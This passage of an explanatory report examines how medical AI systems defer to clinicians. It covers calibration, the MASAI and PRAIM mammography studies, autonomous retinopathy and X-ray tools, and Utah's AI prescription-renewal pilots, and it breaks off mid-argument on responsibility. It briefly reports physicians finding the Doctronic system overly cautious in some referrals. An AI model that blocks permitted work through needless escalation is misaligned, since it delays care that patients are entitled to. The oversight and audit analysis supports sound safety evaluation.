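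The rule gets more complicated when some errors are worse than others. In cancer screening, missing a tumour does far more harm than recalling a healthy woman for tests. If a miss is 100 times worse, a scan with a 3% chance of cancer deserves a closer look, even though calling it normal would be right 97% of the time. Screening software therefore usually sorts scans by their risk of cancer rather than by how likely its best guess is to be right.

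### Knowing which cases are unclear

Real cases aren't labelled as clear or unclear, so the system can defer the wrong ones. Suppose it still defers 2,000 cases, but some of them are clear, and it decides the same number of unclear ones instead. Each clear case swapped for an unclear one adds 0.19 errors on average, because the system's error rate is 15 percentage points higher than the clinician's on unclear cases, and hers is 4 points higher than the system's on clear ones.

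| Share of the 2,000 deferred cases that are really unclear | Total errors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 380 |
| 80% | 456 |
| 50% | 570 |
| 20% (sorting at random) | 684 |

When half of the deferred cases are the wrong ones, the clinic keeps only about a third of the improvement over the system alone. Sorting cases at random is slightly worse than letting the system decide them all.

To sort cases well, the system needs accurate estimates of how likely it is to be wrong. A system is calibrated if these estimates match its actual error rates, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it estimates a 90% chance of being right. If the system in the example estimated a 5% chance of error on the unclear cases, when the true figure is 30%, it would keep them all and make 680 errors.

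Besides being calibrated, the system's estimates of its chance of error have to be higher for hard cases than for easy ones. In this example, the system errs in 680 of 10,000 cases, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every case a 6.8% chance of error, but it couldn't use those identical estimates to sort the cases.

A system can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for some patients. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950 of them. If it is right in 882 of the 900 cases of a common condition, it is right in only 68 of the 100 cases of a rarer one. Those 100 patients face a 32% chance of error, but the system won't defer their cases because it estimates the chance at 5%. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on calibrating models that interpret medical images, cites research in which this kind of miscalibration made deferral harmful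 for under-represented conditions. It also cites findings that models rarely abstain in the cases where abstaining matters clinically.

### Learning the rule from past cases

Developers can also use past cases to learn where clinicians did better than the system. Google's CoDoC was an early medical example. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the existing system's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's interpretation, and the true answer, for instance from a biopsy. It doesn't need the image. From a few hundred cases, it estimates whether the system or the clinicians were more accurate at each score. It typically accepts the system's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician when the score is in between.

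On a large set of old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual workflow without missing more cancers. In simulations where the software could act alone, clinicians had to read only a third of the cases. But the team tested CoDoC only on stored data, not in a clinic. CoDoC also learned from the opinions of clinicians who had read easy mammograms as well as hard ones, and they might do worse if they read only hard ones.

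Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report that researchers studying learned deferral normally simulate the clinicians. Their paper, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, instead uses radiologists' real readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without help from AI. The AI alone was correct on 92.0% of the findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI on 92.3%. A program that learned to choose between the AI and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the program could also choose a radiologist who had seen the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists handled 38% of the cases.

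The best-performing program did just as well without the X-rays, when it was given only the abnormality in question, so it had learned something like a list of who is best at spotting each abnormality. A radiology department could draw up such a list itself. However, the dataset was small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader, so a department might not see the same gain with its own radiologists.

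Who decides better can also change during a single case. *DoC* (2026) describes a system that follows an emergency medical conversation and names a diagnosis once it has enough information. One emergency clinician did the same with 60 transcripts. After 30% of the conversation, the system was right in 42 cases and the clinician in 37, but by the end the clinician was right in 54 and the system in 48. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, the system would be more useful for an early warning than for the final diagnosis.

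### One radiologist or two in Sweden

The strongest evidence for sorting patients comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden, although nearly all the women are healthy. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify the women who need the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI:

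1. Software called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the mammograms that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software can also mark suspicious spots. Radiologists read the mammogram first and turn the marks on at the end.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too, so the trial did not test autonomous use. If the software failed to analyse a mammogram, as happened with 342 women, two radiologists read it as usual.

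*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

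| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (plausible range 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The result was less clear earlier in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that among the first 80,033 women, the detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could just about have been chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got better at using the software, or trusted it more, as they saw which recalled women turned out to have cancer.

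The software gave its top score to 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled. It flagged 655 of these women as extra-high risk. The radiologists were told to recall this group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. If the software had recalled every woman with a top score, it would have sent thousands of healthy women for tests.

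The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers didn't become more common, since these include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, narrowly within that limit. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The trial therefore shows that halving the number of readings for most mammograms did no serious harm, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

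Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The difference is hard to interpret because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need, yet finding these cancers still raises the percentage caught.

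The types of cancer found are mixed evidence of useful early detection. Most of the additional cancers were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, as expected with early detection. There was no increase in the lowest-grade growths still confined to the milk ducts, a common source of needless treatment. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The next rounds of screening should help clarify this, because if cancers are really being detected earlier, fewer will be left to find.

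MASAI tested the sorting and the marks on the images together, so it can't separate their effects. The sorting probably explains most of the saved work, and the marks and scores most of the additional cancers detected. The trial also used one brand of software and one brand of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women. The software's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% of those in the trial got a 10. In a programme with different machines or patients, the same cut-off might send many more or many fewer mammograms to a second radiologist.

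### A larger German study with a weaker design

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women, more than four times as many as MASAI. The study involved 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but they could use software that tagged the least suspicious ones as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed her the spot and prompted her to look again.

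After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and they recalled slightly fewer women. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported advantage comes from the adjustment.

The adjustment was needed because the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. This moved women with cancer into the comparison group and made AI look worse than it was. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and adjusted their analysis. Their result held up under several alternative methods, but no adjustment can rule out every difference between mammograms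 that radiologists chose to read with AI and those they didn't. MASAI's random assignment avoids this problem, so PRAIM is best read as a sign that MASAI's result can carry over to more sites, machines and radiologists.

PRAIM gives more detail on what each part of the software did. The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They changed their minds after 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The safety net works much like the "merely reactive" system that Kempt and Nagel suggested, since it responds only after the radiologist has decided.

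The software tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20. Each reading of a tagged mammogram took 39 seconds on average, so reading all of them twice takes about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found, not counting the time spent on recalls. Applying the deferral rule means judging whether those hours would do more good elsewhere, as they might where women wait weeks for a biopsy.

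Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. In the actual study, radiologists did read the tagged mammograms, but often quickly. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 for untagged ones, so they may have missed some cancers that the software also missed.

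### Results that no clinician checks

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, already works without a clinician reading the images. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device of this kind. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends referral to an eye specialist; otherwise it recommends screening again in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, and the patient needs new photographs or an eye examination.

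Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company behind the device, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. It caught 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy, correctly cleared 91% of those without it, and gave a result for 96% of patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them, along with about 80 people without it, and send 13 home untreated. The specialist would catch the false alarms, but the 13 missed patients would not be checked again until their next screening. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so yearly screening is a reasonable safeguard.

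The authorisation reflects these limits. It covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it excludes people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. The software also leaves out parts of a full eye examination, such as checking for glaucoma. Eye specialists still examine the people it refers, decide on treatment and carry it out.

The main benefit may be that more people get screened. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published by Risa Wolf and colleagues in 2024, everyone offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. But when the software found a problem, only 16 of 25 patients went on to see a specialist.

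Chest X-rays are harder, because software that clears them has to rule out many diseases instead of one. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for software that reports X-rays without abnormalities, with no radiologist involved. In a 2023 study, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested such software on X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. The software was much more cautious than the radiologists, whose original reports had missed 28% of the abnormal X-rays. But it would have relieved them of fewer than one X-ray in ten.

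Later systems clear more X-rays. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found that software could identify half of the normal X-rays while remaining very sensitive to urgent findings. Since only 29% of the X-rays were normal, this would spare radiologists about 15% of their reports. A review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, puts the average share of normal X-rays identified at over 40%, with mean sensitivity of up to 97.8%. It describes this as safe, but notes that large studies in real practice are scarce and only a few countries have overcome the legal barriers.

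How safe the software is depends on how common abnormal X-rays are where it is used. Suppose it clears 40% of normal X-rays and 2.2% of abnormal ones. In a hospital where 7,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, it clears 1,200 normal X-rays and 154 abnormal ones, so about one in nine of its "normal" reports is wrong. In a screening programme where 500 of 10,000 are abnormal, it clears 3,800 normal X-rays and 11 abnormal ones, so about one report in 350 is wrong. Many abnormalities are trivial, such as an old healed rib fracture, but the hospital would still need to know which kinds the software clears.

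*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which considers the idea for the United Kingdom, lists the definition of "normal" among the unsolved problems, along with compliance with radiation and data protection rules and the lack of a framework for who answers for errors. It recommends continued monitoring after software goes into use. Radiologists would still read every X-ray the software didn't clear, which in these studies is most of them.

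### What deferral leaves for the clinician

Deferral reduces work by less than it reduces the number of cases, because the remaining cases take longer. In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 59% of mammograms as normal. Based on average reading times, removing these would save only about 46% of the radiologists' reading time, and the average time per remaining mammogram would be a third longer than before. If managers still set quotas by the old average, radiologists would have to rush the hardest cases.

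Clinicians may also decide deferred cases worse than they would without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They asked 259 hospital clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. For some clinicians, the software withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

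On the conditions where the software was likely to be wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Those who saw the wrong predictions were right 50% of the time, and those who saw the deferral message were right 55% of the time, which wasn't clearly different from working alone. But the kind of error changed. Clinicians working alone failed to give 31% of the treatments patients needed, while those who saw the deferral message failed to give 42%. Perhaps they took the lack of a prediction about heart failure as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that.

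If something similar raised the clinician's error rate on the 2,000 unclear cases from 15% to 20%, the division in the example would result in 480 errors instead of 380, still fewer than either decider alone would make. CoDoC and most other tests of deferral assume this doesn't happen, because they use opinions clinicians gave under ordinary conditions.

Deferral can also change the mix of cases people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (*Too Much of the Same*, 2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung was rare. When the software deferred about 10% of all X-rays, it deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. They then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into two types. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, while those who saw an even mix classified 72% correctly. The first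 group seem to have doubted themselves after a long run of the same answer and switched.

This is the opposite of the usual problem with rare targets, where people miss the uncommon type. The participants were judging galaxies, with no training or feedback, so the experiment can't show which mistake a radiologist would make. But it gives a hospital a reason to measure clinicians' accuracy specifically on deferred cases.

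There is little evidence for remedies. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had used decision support before missed 2 percentage points more treatments after a deferral, compared with 13 points more for the others. This suggests that practice helps, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers didn't test training. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that the mix of cases may be uneven, but they didn't test this either. The MASAI trial did something similar by showing radiologists each mammogram's risk score, so that they would expect few cancers among the low scores and more among the high ones. The trial's good overall result is encouraging, but it didn't test the effect of showing the scores separately.

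A clinic could also return some routine cases to the clinician, which would keep her in practice and make her mix of cases more normal. In the example, giving her 500 of the clear cases would add about 20 errors, because she errs in 5% of them and the system in 1%. The clinic can avoid the extra errors by having her decide these cases only for practice while the system's decisions stand.

Deferral can't catch errors the system makes confidently. In the example, the system makes 80 such errors among the clear cases, and no clinician sees them. MASAI reduced this risk by having at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram, but some cancers still get low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, so the rest would have had a single reading. A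 newer version did no better on interval cancers, although it gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Some interval cancers aren't visible on the earlier mammogram, so neither a better score nor a second radiologist would find them all.

Auditing a random sample can show whether confident errors are becoming more common. A clinician who checks 400 of the 8,000 clear cases should find about 4 errors if the system's error rate is still 1%, and about 20 if it has risen to 5%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. An audit of this size is too small to detect rarer errors. PRAIM's radiologists found one cancer in every 7,700 or so mammograms tagged normal, so a sample of 400 would almost certainly contain none. Screening programmes can instead follow patients through cancer registries, as MASAI did, but the results take about two years, and by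 then the programmes may be using a different version of the software.

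## Raising autonomy in steps: Utah's AI prescription pilots

Utah plans to rely on this kind of audit in the final phase of a pilot that lets software renew prescriptions. At first a physician approves every renewal, and the state allows lighter checks as evidence accumulates. The drugs include lisinopril, so the pilot is a real version of the refill clinic in the earlier examples.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the state and Doctronic signed it in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026 and charges patients $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

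### What happens to a request

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, the dose and the name, and if it can't match them to her, it tells her that it can't help.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If she has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
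4. The system asks about eight things: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, recent changes in her health (including whether she has had the necessary laboratory tests), allergies, and symptoms.
5. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, or passes the case to a physician.

The system is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. It has to defer if the information conflicts, if the patient may be having a complication from the drug, or if the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't define. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

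| Phase | Patients | The physician's part |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Reviews 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The physician starts in the loop and later becomes an auditor. Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with the system, but the pilot agreement doesn't set a minimum score for moving to the next phase.

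Each group of drugs now becomes eligible for phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve the move. The signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total before the state amended it. The health law scholar Michelle Mello's commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), gives that original figure. Fortune (2026), however, reported in January, from interviews with Doctronic's founders, that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each category of drug.

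### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system went live. It also warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

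The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They replied that the pilot was still in phase one and that, since a physician reviewed every decision, they considered it as safe as ordinary care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and they invited the board to look at the concordance and escalation figures.

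This answer was reasonable for patients using the service in April but poor for later patients, because the pilot is meant to remove the safeguard the state was relying on. The American College of Physicians raised this problem in a letter to the board's chair, writing that concordance rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use.

The board's argument also has a weakness, because patients can stay on an outdated treatment even when a busy physician signs every refill. The approval rates at the Mayo Clinic suggest that this happens. Doctronic's patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, which reduces the risk. To justify a suspension on these grounds, the board needed to show that the software would do worse than the current refill process. The office has since formed a working group with the board, which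 comments on new proposals before the state approves them.

### What the system can't see

The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave a more specific reason for concern in an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Doctronic can renew blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. Software can detect such a change only if the patient reports it or it appears in her records.

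The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. For a patient taking lisinopril, a full record might also show potassium and creatinine levels, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. These are most of the facts needed to renew the prescription safely.

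On the other hand, human prescribers often work without a full record as well. Telehealth companies refill prescriptions for people they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency 30-day refill without asking the prescriber. The office admits that the comparison is imperfect, because long-term treatment is where past test results matter most. It considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a drug only if it can retrieve the patient's record or she accepts a free telehealth appointment.
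- **Option B:** Doctronic recommends one or the other, and if the patient declines, it records why and can still renew the drug.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The office recommended Option B because it feared that Option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also thought a full record would add little safety, because the drug list already left out the riskiest drugs and physicians were still checking every renewal.

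These reasons are weaker than they look. Under Option A, a patient without a regular doctor could still get her renewal by accepting the free appointment. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes lisinopril and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. And physicians will stop checking every renewal in advance once phase one ends. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, described the problem this way: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Option B is defensible while a physician approves each renewal, but Option A would be the better rule for autonomous use, at least for drugs like lisinopril.

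The same memorandum proposes stricter rules for some drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the system would ask about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results, a visit with a physician after about 90 days, and a review twice a year. People taking prednisone long-term would see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter. Anyone on chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office proposed nothing similar for lisinopril, although nurses at the clinic with the 2011 protocol checked potassium and creatinine every year. The office has since removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) from the list.

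### Results up to September 2026

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a safety update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic rated none of the cases in which physicians disagreed with the system above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

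The lack of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring. Doctronic must report any harm it learns about, but the early phases don't require anyone to contact patients afterwards, which the researchers in Kenya did. If a patient went to hospital with dangerously high potassium, her doctors might never connect it to the renewal.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports percentages from the first five months, shown below as numbers per 1,000 cases.

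| The system's decision | Cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information, such as laboratory results) |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the system overly cautious) |

Physicians therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that Doctronic's better-known figure of 97% covers only the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and approval by either counted as agreement.

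This method can only raise the score, because nobody sought a second opinion when the first physician agreed. If second physicians had also reviewed those cases and questioned 9% of them, as the first physicians did, both physicians would have approved about 83% of the recommended renewals. Neither 83% nor 97% is the correct figure, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the counting rule. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the state began an independent review only later.

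Fortune reports an even higher figure, saying the system matches clinicians' decisions in 99.2% of cases. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which Doctronic's founders co-wrote and which didn't test refills. The system and the clinicians chose compatible treatments in 99.2% of those visits, but they gave the same top diagnosis in only 81%.

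The latest figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That share is hard to reconcile with the system recommending renewal in 72% of cases, but the two figures may count different things. People who failed the identity check or gave up halfway might appear only among the requests.

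Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. If these 13 were among the completed renewals, the rate was above 2%. Doctronic says there were no adverse events, and in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. But the disagreements suggest that the physicians were catching problems. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

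The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, so "completed by the AI" probably means the system prepared a renewal and a physician approved it. With fewer than 600 renewals in total, at most two drug groups could have reached 250 each. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and in November Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

### How much 250 cases can show

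Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So a clean record in 250 cases is compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with as many as one serious error per 83 renewals. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors a month at that rate, with 1,000 renewals |
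|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | about 100 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |

The 28 in the first row is roughly what each group of drugs would have contributed under the original rule, because the signed drug list has at least nine classes and 250 divided by nine is about 28. If the groups resemble these classes, counting 250 per group was a real improvement. Drugs in the same class can still differ greatly. Lisinopril and flecainide are both listed as cardiovascular, but the state would have learned very little about flecainide from hundreds of safe lisinopril renewals.

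A different problem in phase three is that audits could miss rare serious errors for months or years. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error in every 1,000. A 10% audit would include one of these errors about every 10 months on average, and a 5% audit about every 20. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, auditors would need about 30 months with the 10% audit or 60 with the 5% audit, but Utah can extend a pilot to three years at most.

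If errors were more frequent, an audit would find the first one sooner, but it wouldn't protect patients any better before then. On average, a 10% audit finds its first error only after ten have happened, and a 5% audit after 20, whether that takes a month or two years. This assumes that the auditor recognises the error, which she may not if she has no laboratory results either.

Choosing the cases better would help more than slightly enlarging the sample. If the riskiest tenth of renewals contained 80% of the serious errors, a physician who reviewed that tenth would find a serious error about every five weeks, with no more work than a 10% random audit. She would still need a small random sample in case errors occurred where she didn't expect them. Pharmacy and hospital records could also reveal harm from renewals she didn't review.

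Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under staged designs. Episodic review isn't bad in itself, since continuous review has no value if the physician signs everything without looking. The objection is stronger when the state ends continuous review after too few cases to rule out rare, serious errors.

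Software changes can also make earlier evidence less applicable. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its referrals too cautious. That could spare patients needless delays, but a setting that approves the 87 renewals referred too cautiously might also approve some of the 193 that physicians agreed should be referred. The first 250 cases tested the old setting. The office says it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution. If it allows the change, it could return the affected drugs to phase one.

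### Why agreement can't show that a system is better

Utah's main measure is concordance, which treats the physician's answer as correct. Every disagreement counts against the system, even when the physician is wrong, so a system can at best equal the physician on this measure.

Suppose that physicians make the wrong yes-or-no decision in 100 of 1,000 renewals. Here are three systems that the state might test.

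| System | Errors in 1,000 renewals | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 90% |
| Errs in 4% of cases, independently of the physicians | 40 | 87% |
| Copies the physicians' habits, mistakes included, and differs at random in 10 cases | 108 | 99% |

If the state required 95% agreement, only the worst of the three would pass. Real physicians may err less often than this on refills, but the problem remains unless they are nearly perfect. Seeing the system's recommendation before deciding may also sway reviewers towards it, which would raise the agreement rate without improving accuracy.

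To find out whether the AI or the physicians decide better, independent reviewers could judge the disagreements blind, using the patient's full record. They could skip the agreements for this purpose, because two sides that agree on a yes-or-no decision are either both right or both wrong. The second system in the table would disagree with the physicians 132 times, and good reviewers would side with it in 96 of those cases. Doctronic's second physicians did something similar, but they saw only the information the AI had gathered.

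Concordance is still useful for catching a very bad system or a sudden change after an update. It also fits the agreement's stated aim of "clinical equivalency" with physicians rather than superiority. But even perfect concordance can't reveal mistakes that the system and the physicians share. If neither has a patient's potassium results, both may approve a renewal that puts her in hospital.

### First prescriptions for acne

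In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, all of which could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, as Doctronic and Legion do. Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's system goes further than the refill companies' systems because it diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription.

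*AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that patients can get a prescription without a doctor's visit. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. In the first stage, a doctor can approve a prescription without seeing the patient. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires Nolla to follow an attached safety plan for 12 months. According to the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must at first approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, the system can prescribe by itself, and physicians review its decisions afterwards.

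| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Two physicians, for 100 patients |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |
| Review of every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| Long-term audit | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

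The patient numbers for Nolla come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That article mentions only one physician in the first stage, while the state's FAQ lists two. It also describes reviews in the second stage as daily rather than weekly, as they are in the FAQ.

Nolla's system can choose only from approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must turn away or refer minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. A severe adverse event would stop autonomous prescribing at once and bring back full physician review. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it has no provision for automatically reducing the system's autonomy. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*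 that the state has also brought in outside evaluators for the new pilots.

The 95% requirement is better than no figure, but it is still a concordance rate, and 100 patients is a small sample. If physicians agreed with a system 92% of the time in the long run, it would still reach 95% in nearly one in five samples of that size. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, but this figure has the same limits as Doctronic's.

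The office applies heavier scrutiny to Nolla because starting a treatment carries more responsibility than continuing one. That is true for the same drug, but these drugs carry very different risks. The wrong acne cream will usually cause sore skin, though the system could also mistake a more serious condition for acne. Renewing a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer can kill her. The office's own rule requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that rule, the office should have required a second physician and an automatic return to full review for blood thinners before requiring them for acne cream.

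## Who is responsible when a system makes most of the decision?

Suppose software renews a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, and she dies. Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves patients' usual legal remedies in place, so her family could sue, but they would probably have to show that someone was at fault. If a physician had signed the renewal, the family would at least know whom to blame. Some people think this is reason enough to keep a clinician involved, even where that doesn't make decisions more accurate.

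### The argument from responsibility

1. When a careless decision harms a patient, someone should answer for it.
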